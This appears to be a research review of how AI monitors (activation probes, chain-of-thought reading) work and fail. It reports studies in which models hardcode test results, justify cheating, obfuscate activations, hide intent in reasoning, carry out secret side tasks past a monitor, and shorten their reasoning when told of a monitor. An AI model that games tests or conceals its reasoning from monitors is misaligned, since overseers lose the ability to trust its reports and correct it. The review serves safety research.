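
Training favours the behaviour with the highest number in each row. It favours honesty only when both penalties are large, and even then only because undetected cheating was so rare at the start.

### A coding task with a deception probe

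Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied this problem in a coding environment where models learn to cheat without being told to. The model has to write a Python function and can see the test case that will grade it, so it can *hardcode* the expected result instead of solving the problem. The researchers lowered the reward when a probe on the model's activations detected deception. Training of this kind can end in four ways:

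- **Honesty.** The model solves the problem.
- **Open deception.** The model hardcodes the result and the probe detects it, for example because the penalty is too small to matter.
- **An obfuscated policy.** The model still cheats, but writes text that the probe scores as honest, usually by adding a justification.
- **Obfuscated activations.** The model writes deceptive text, but its internal representations have changed and the probe no longer detects the deception.

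A researcher can tell the two kinds of obfuscation apart by running the trained model's text through the original model and applying the probe to the original model's activations. If the score is low in both models, the wording is responsible. If it is low only in the trained model, training has changed the activations.

The probe penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Some models described hardcoding as a sensible engineering decision, while others hardcoded the result in the graded part and admitted it elsewhere. By the end of training, these answers often had lower deception scores than honest ones, so an auditor who ranked answers by the probe would have trusted the hardcoded answers most.

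When both penalties were large enough, all four models that Taufeeque and colleagues studied became honest. They passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat, so the penalties didn't make them worse at the task. This is good evidence that training with a probe can improve a model's behaviour as well as the probe's readings, at least on tasks that the model can solve honestly.

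### Why the penalty mainly changes the text

Taufeeque and colleagues also proved that standard reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on the activations to fool a probe. When a reward depends on activations, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the model's weights has two parts:

slope = average of (reward × slope of log *p*(text)) + average of (slope of the reward for a fixed text)

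The first part changes which texts the model writes, while the second would change the activations that produce a text without changing the text itself. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the first part because they treat the reward as a fixed number. A developer who puts the probe's score into an ordinary training loss and computes gradients through the probe also includes the second part.

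This result doesn't guarantee that the activations stay readable. Text and activations come from the same weights, so any update that makes a text more likely also alters the activations. If some of these changes lower the probe's score, the affected answers will receive more reward and become more common. The experiments were also short compared with training at the leading companies. A probe that misses one deceptive answer in 10,000 would leave about 100 in a million unpenalised.

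### Probes that failed without a penalty

Activations changed even when the reward didn't depend on the probe. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues added a penalty for long answers but none for deception, which made hardcoding the best strategy. Before this training, general deception probes trained on other tasks ranked deceptive answers above honest ones about 99% of the time. As the models learned to hardcode, this fell to between 38% and 66%, where 50% is guessing. These results included general probes that the researchers trained after the reinforcement learning, so refitting the probes didn't solve the problem.

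The models' stated opinions changed too. Before training, 10% to 40% of their responses called hardcoding acceptable, and afterwards 45% to 65% did. The models may have come to represent hardcoding as honest. If so, the probes failed because they measured something closer to "I am doing what I shouldn't" than to "this answer games the test".

A new probe trained on examples from the coding task detected hardcoding perfectly, so the information was still there. But training that probe required knowing that hardcoding was the problem and having labelled examples of it. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of misconduct would have only the general probes, and could mistake their low readings for good behaviour. Adding the probe penalty didn't increase this drift, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving probes out of training.

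### Should developers train on probes?

Training against monitoring signals is widely known as "the most forbidden technique", after the title of a blog post by Zvi. The main argument against it is that developers need to keep some measure of the model out of training. If they use their best probes to train the model, they learn very little from a clean reading on those probes afterwards.

On the other hand, all alignment training optimises an imperfect measure, including training on final answers. A developer can train on one probe and keep others, from different layers and data, to check the result. This works only if the probes don't all fail together, and the failure of the general deception probes suggests that they sometimes do.

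Experiments so far have had mixed results:

- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the training method mattered. When models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, standard probes could still detect toxicity afterwards. When the probe's score was instead a term in supervised fine-tuning, the models partly evaded the probe, and the method did no better than the baselines.
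- Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so drift in the trained model couldn't affect the reward. Together with the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and the probes still worked as monitors.
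- Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the very behaviour that a probe was meant to detect, provided they evaded it. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so the activations had changed as well as the wording. Some types of probe held up much better than others.

These results may differ because the model in Goodfire's case had an honest way to earn a high reward, which was to admit when it didn't know something, while the model in Gupta and Jenner's case had no honest way to do so. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) confirms the general risk that activations can look harmless to a monitor while harmful behaviour continues.

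Researchers also disagree about retraining the probe regularly during training. Retraining might keep the probe accurate as the model's representations change, or it might gradually favour models that no probe can read. Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining made little difference to how often their models became honest. For now, the evidence supports using probes in training when the model can reach an honest solution and the developer keeps independent measures out of training. It doesn't support treating the training probe's own score as proof of success.

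### Why ungraded reasoning is informative

The usual advice is not to grade reasoning text at all. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the chain of thought is much like activations in that it matters to training only if it helps to produce a good answer. A model can therefore write down an intention to cheat in its reasoning without losing reward for it, though it would lose reward for writing the same words in the final answer.

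They give two reasons why a model might reveal such things. It may *need* to write them down, as with METR's complex clues, because a transformer can take only so many consecutive steps without writing. Or it may have a *propensity* to think out loud. Grading is a bigger threat to the propensity, since a model that doesn't need a sentence loses nothing by leaving it out. Even a model that needs to write may not need to include the incriminating part.

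In 2025, OpenAI tested a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning, and found it very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI then trained models directly on the content of their reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, this could improve performance in the short run, but some misbehaviour remained and the model could learn to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to the reasoning of its most advanced models.

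### How grading the answer changes the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues show that a penalty on the final answer can also alter the reasoning. The probability of a whole response is the probability of its reasoning times the probability of its answer given that reasoning. A penalty on the answer therefore produces an update proportional to

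penalty × [slope of log *p*(reasoning) + slope of log *p*(answer given reasoning)]

in the direction that makes the penalised response less likely.

The first term changes the reasoning directly. Later words depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to answers that look safe, and training reinforces both. The second term acts only on the answer, but the same weights produce the reasoning, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

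Each route has its own remedy. *Reward targeting* drops the penalty from the first term, so the penalty no longer reinforces safe-looking reasoning. *Mind and face* uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so training one doesn't change the other's weights.

Drori and colleagues tried both in three tasks, averaging ten runs for each result. They penalised answers that showed a certain behaviour. They also checked the reasoning with the same test, but did not include the outcome of that check in the reward.

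In the first task, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that it could reliably find only by reading the script that checked answers. When the researchers penalised mentions of reading the script in the output, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time but mentioned the script less in its reasoning. The two remedies together eliminated this drop in mentions and kept the reward high.

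In the second, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial without writing out the expanded derivative in its answer. The expansion disappeared from the reasoning too, and the remedies restored most of it. This isn't obfuscation in the sense used here, because the penalised behaviour was writing the expansion, and that behaviour did disappear. The result shows only that grading an answer can change the method a model uses to reach it.

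The problem is clearest in the third task, where Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct options were random, so it could do well only by following a hint in the prompt. After training penalised answers that mentioned the hint, the model mentioned it much less in its reasoning but kept using it. Each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but reduced the reward, and the two together brought the reward close to zero. The paper's abstract reports better monitorability and task performance overall, but this holds for only two of the three tasks.

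A different approach is to reward informative reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes to maximise the information that the reasoning *Z* carries about the output *O*, given the prompt *X*. For any property *Y* of the output, such as whether it cheats,

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

The developer wants the first term on the right to be large but doesn't have to specify *Y* in advance. The total can also rise because the last term does, for instance if the reasoning contains more detail about the code but less about cheating. The paper assumes that training adds relevant information and never removes any. That is reasonable when nothing else discourages disclosure, but much less so when a monitor penalises it.

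### Accidental grading at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculated rewards. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

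The damage depends on whether the reward code used the reasoning it had access to. A program that checks a number in a spreadsheet would give the same reward whatever the reasoning contained. But in some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to judge the quality of a response and might well give a lower score to a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

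Anthropic's related tests are inconclusive. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on maths problems, so in that domain it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. But paraphrasing can't reveal what a model leaves out, which is the main worry about grading. In another test, the model had to carry out a secret side task while a monitor watched. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The exposure could have contributed to this increase, but so could greater general ability.

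In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research points out that a separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. The chance that 100 random episodes would include none of the affected ones is about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, the same check would have found nothing at least 99% of the time, so Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

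Redwood is less certain that the errors did much harm. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, mainly because Claude sometimes does its thinking in the final answer, so training on answers also shapes how it thinks. This would be an example of the spillover that Drori and colleagues describe.

The problem continued in later models. The investment site Webull, summarising a more recent Anthropic report, says that it affected an estimated 2.7% or more of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

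### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported a similar error in May 2026. A new automated system detected that graders had received the model's reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses.

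Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after the accidental grading. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose, and all but one of these runs did so on more samples than the training of any of the released models had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

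Redwood says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowers the reward only there. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 responses in a million. (The figure in the review is ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake.) Neither the graders' average scores nor a monitorability score based on more common behaviour would reveal such a small effect. But in a very large training run, it might teach the model not to mention the wish. Redwood puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

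Even then, the reasoning might reveal a harmful action when the model attempts one, because the model may need to plan it in writing. But researchers would lose the stray remarks that reveal a disposition before the model acts on it. A constant monitorability score is therefore better evidence that a monitor will catch misconduct than that the reasoning still reveals as much about the model's aims as it once did.

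Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may also inherit habits from older models. Anthropic used transcripts from previous Claude models early in Mythos Preview's training. The training of those Claude models traces back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood has the same concern about OpenAI's models. If the habits are inherited, correcting the reward code wouldn't fully undo the effects of past grading.

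### Training what a model would say if asked

In all these cases, the danger is that a signal improves while the behaviour stays the same. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report a case where training changed both. They reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of things it might say, then changing what it *would* say about a situation might change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. They call the method *counterfactual reflection training*. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, they

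1. sampled 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had the model start on them, and cut each attempt off at a random turn;
2. added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?";
3. gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task;
4. removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to write the reflection without them.

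The training rewarded only the words of the reflection, not the actions before it. When the researchers later tested the model, they never asked it to reflect.

The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to write a progress summary, and another model graded the summary's dishonesty from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second test, 100 prompts gave the model a professional role to play and a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating a client's legal risk to justify higher fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

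The Jacobian lens showed a matching change. Before the trained model wrote anything, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent than in the original model. To check whether these representations mattered, the researchers ablated the directions for the ethics and reflection words whose prominence had increased most, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original model, before / after ablation | Trained model, before / after ablation |
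|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.05 / 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, ablating the new representations removed most of the improvement but did not change the original model's score. General damage to the network is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and the new representations seem to have produced most of the honest behaviour.

The evidence from the hidden instructions is weaker. Ablation also made the original model more deceptive, so part of the trained model's increase in deception may not have come from the training. Ablation reduced the gap between the two models only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the trained model's improvement must depend on something other than the ablated words, such as representations outside the researchers' list or changes that the lens doesn't show.

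Signal and behaviour may have moved together here because the training never rewarded the lens reading, so nothing in training encouraged the model to produce words like "honestly" in its middle layers independently of their function there. If a developer rewarded those words directly, the reading could become much less informative, and the ablation would have to be repeated to check whether the reading was still related to honesty.

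## Can a model control these signals deliberately?

Training with reward changes these signals by changing the model's weights. A prompt can also change them while the weights stay fixed, for example by telling the model to think about bread while it copies a sentence, or to reason in capital letters. Safety researchers worry more about a model that changes its activations or reasoning without being asked, in order to mislead whoever reads them.

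Nearly all the experiments so far test whether a model can control a signal when asked. A model that fails probably can't use the signal to deceive anyone either. But success shows only that the model has this ability, not how often it would use it without being asked.

### Learning to move a score

In neurofeedback, people watch a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. For example, someone who fears spiders might look at pictures of them while a display shows a score for the strength of their fear response, and try whatever seems to lower the score.

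Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They

1. recorded a model's activations on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour;
2. chose a direction in the activations and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 by its position along that direction;
3. showed the model up to 256 of these sentences with their labels;
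4. told it to imitate one of the labels, either by writing a new sentence or while processing a sentence that they had prefilled as its reply.

The models shifted their activations towards the requested label in both versions, but much less with the prefilled sentence. Control was strongest along a direction that a morality probe had found. It was weaker along directions with no obvious meaning, especially those that explained little of the variation in the activations. Control was generally stronger in later layers and larger models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it dropped sharply at the last layer.

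In September 2026, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed without access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and so could anyone else who read the examples. Prefilling the reply doesn't fully solve this problem, because the model may still prepare to write a kind sentence, and its activations on the inserted words may reflect that plan.

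Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. Four models were told to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score from 0 to 100, but were not told that the score came from a probe on their activations. In some sessions the score rewarded a particular property, for example positive sentiment. In others it was reversed, by subtracting it from 100, and in the rest it was random. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's output rose in all three conditions, so much of the rise did not depend on what the score rewarded.

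After correction for multiple testing, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the right direction. Half of the comparisons concerned the activations, and the other half concerned how the model classified the sentence when asked. All the effects were small (under half a standard deviation) and inconsistent across models, with 19 of 30 comparisons significant for Qwen3-8B but only 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models didn't show reliable control. That is fair, but 45 is many more than we would expect by chance after such a correction, so some models probably did respond to the feedback.

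The objection matters more for claims about introspection than for monitoring. A probe's reading is less trustworthy if the model shifts it while the text stays the same, whether or not the model had special access to its activations. But a morality probe is working normally when its reading changes because the model wrote a kinder sentence.

### Holding the sentence fixed

In October, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations separately in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They computed 42 scores from a model's activations. Most were designed to be hard to guess from the text, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They scaled each score so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points.

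When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points in the requested direction over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But when the researchers fed the sentences to other models and reported those models' scores back to the writers instead, both writers moved them by similar amounts. The writers could learn from the feedback alone which sentences scored well.

The researchers then prefilled the same sentence at every turn, for 30 turns, in ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They paired each session with control sessions that showed random scores, and calculated

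control = (real − random, when told to maximise) − (real − random, when told to minimise)

Suppose real feedback raises a score by 3 points when the model is trying to raise it and by 2 points when the model is trying to lower it. The model's control is only the difference, 1 point, because subtracting removes any effect the feedback has regardless of the goal.

Three models showed small but significant control: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma 4 31B (0.4). The other seven were all within 0.2 points of zero. Word choice can't explain these results, since the words never changed, so this is the best evidence from neurofeedback that some models can influence their own activations. But the effect is tiny compared with the normal range.

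Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with probes for deception and five other properties, using sentences that the probes flagged. On average, no model lowered the scores as instructed, and letting the models reason first didn't help. Yet the scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even when the feedback was random. For anyone using such probes in long conversations, this drift is a much bigger problem than any deliberate control measured so far.

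### Thinking about bread on request

Models have much more control when the prompt names a concept. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 open models to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about a concept such as bread. They found each concept's direction by comparing activations on different prompts, as in the experiments with injected concepts, and measured how strongly that direction appeared while the model copied the sentence.

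Thinking about the concept increased its strength by 14 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 0.8 in GPT-OSS 20B, compared with copying without an instruction. When asked for one of four intensities, most models produced stronger readings for higher requests. No model could restrict the concept to a particular layer. Gemma 3 27B could hold a concept in mind while factoring polynomials without losing accuracy, although the effect was no longer clear on the hardest problems.

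This ability didn't depend on model size. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.54, and newer models in most families did worse than older ones. The ability seems to emerge from ordinary training. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training was meant to produce the ability.

The effects are probably larger than in neurofeedback because the word is already in the prompt, and attention can carry its representation to the sentence. A model that receives only a score has to find the right direction by trial and error.

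When told *not* to think about the concept, most models kept it at about the same level as when nobody mentioned it, and monitors that had easily detected it usually missed it. This doesn't yet show that a model can hide a thought, because copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't require thinking about bread, and a reading without "bread" may be accurate. To demonstrate concealment, a researcher would have to show that the model was using a concept that the readings missed.

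### Silent sums and white bears

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a model can also work on one thing while writing about another. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" and "lemon", along with words for the activity itself, such as "thoughts" and "imagery". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The written sentence contained no trace of either task, so in this case only the activations could have revealed them.

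A concept appeared in the lens much less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it. The instruction "don't think about" reduced its appearance less than "ignore" did. Psychologists call a similar result in people the white bear effect, because people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

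Mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens output almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Comparing with prompts that never mention the concept therefore exaggerates the model's control. The difference between "think about" and "ignore" instructions is better evidence, since both mention the concept.

Different methods may explain why these results seem inconsistent with the near-complete suppression in open models. Kowalski and colleagues mainly averaged a concept's strength over the whole sentence, while Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the concept ranked first in the lens's list even once, at any layer and position. A brief appearance would barely change the average but would still count as a full trial.

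When Claude failed to suppress a thought, the lens sometimes showed "damn". Gurnee and colleagues treat this as a sign that post-training leads the model to monitor its own behaviour. The word suggests that the model registered the failure, but not that it acted on it. To help settle whether it did, researchers could remove the direction for "damn" and check whether later attempts at suppression get worse.

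Suppressing a concept can also leave traces of it in the text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that models told to avoid a concept mostly stopped naming it, but their text was still closer to it in meaning than text from prompts without the concept. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Following instructions about how to reason

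The main study of control over written reasoning is OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026). It tested 13 reasoning models on problems from existing benchmarks, each with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. *Controllability* is the share of responses in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

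The rate at which models followed instructions about their reasoning ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) notes that models readily follow such instructions in their final answers.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why the reasoning is so much harder to control. One possible reason is that developers train models to follow instructions in their answers but try not to grade the reasoning. This would fit the finding that reinforcement learning on maths problems reduced one Olmo model's controllability more than tenfold.

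Larger open models had somewhat more control, although the benefit of size tapered off. Models that reasoned for longer had less control. This could be partly because a longer text has more places to break a rule. A model with a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each sentence would comply throughout 100 sentences 37% of the time, but throughout 300 sentences only 5% of the time.

A little training can make models better at following instructions about their reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026), in work published by METR, fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed such instructions. Average controllability rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on OpenAI's test, which used mostly different instructions. They suggest the training brought out an ability the models already had.

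### The problem with "Okay"

Van Deventer and colleagues found in October 2026 that some of these failures happen at the first word. The probability that Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" was 99.89% without an instruction about the reasoning and still 99.40% with one. If the task is to write in capitals, "Okay" already breaks the rule, and the model tends to continue as it began. The instruction made compliant openings more likely, but their total probability still averaged below 0.25%.

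The researchers then prevented two models from starting with "Okay" or "Alright". On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.08 to 0.25 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.03 to 0.23 in OLMo 3.1 32B. When the prompt also included an example of compliant reasoning, average compliance reached 0.49 in Qwen and 0.37 in OLMo.

This makes low controllability less reassuring. A model could begin its reasoning with "Okay" and still deliberately leave something out, so a test that it fails at the first word may underestimate what it could do later.

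Leaving something out also seems to be a different ability from adding or restyling text. Prefilling a compliant opening helped much less when the task was to omit a word. Across 12 models, those that were good at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omission, so a single average can obscure how well a model omits things, which is the ability that matters most for concealment.

But leaving out a word is much easier than leaving out an idea. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh's examples, GPT-OSS-20B had to solve a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty". It succeeded by not naming the principle, and a monitor with some knowledge of physics could probably still have followed the reasoning.

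More direct evidence came in November. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to have more control over their reasoning can disclose less in it, even if they weren't trained to evade a monitor.

### A sharp rise in GPT-6 Astra

Controllability is no longer low in all frontier models. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh report 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. The news site Forkast, reporting on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

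OpenAI accepts that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It bases this conclusion largely on tests in which the model is told to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

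### Control of one signal without the other

Control of activations and control of reasoning are measured in different units, so we can't tell which signal a given model controls better. But we can compare how models rank on each, and the rankings don't always agree. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.40 for control of its activations, ahead of the much larger GLM-5.2 at 0.27. For control of reasoning, a version of the same OLMo model scored 0.03, while GLM-5.2 scored about 0.50. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a low score on one signal doesn't guarantee a low score on the other.

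The strongest models have been tested least for control over their activations. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, and the fixed-sentence experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues tested larger models, but only from the Claude 4.5 generation. None of these studies measured how well GPT-6 Astra can control its activations. Most of the concepts tested were also harmless ones like bread, and representations of deception or of being in a test may be easier or harder for a model to control.

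There is even less evidence on whether models control these signals without being asked. OpenAI's first study found that telling models about a monitor slightly increased their compliance with instructions about their reasoning. According to Astra's system card, as quoted by the technology site Gizmodo, telling the model about a monitor was enough in one evaluation that it "can result in the model disproportionately shortening its CoT". Nobody told Astra to write less, but it may not have been trying to mislead, because a model might write more briefly for any reader.

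A better test would give a model an incentive instead of an instruction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used a simple version, with prompts that promised a reward or a punishment for thinking about a word. To test for deception, researchers could choose a task on which the model sometimes cheats and have a monitor read its reasoning in every run. They could tell the model about the monitor in some runs, say that a colleague will read its reasoning in others, and say nothing about a reader in the rest. If the model cheated equally often in all three conditions, but the monitor caught it less often only when the model had been told about the monitor, that would be good evidence that the model was hiding something from the monitor.
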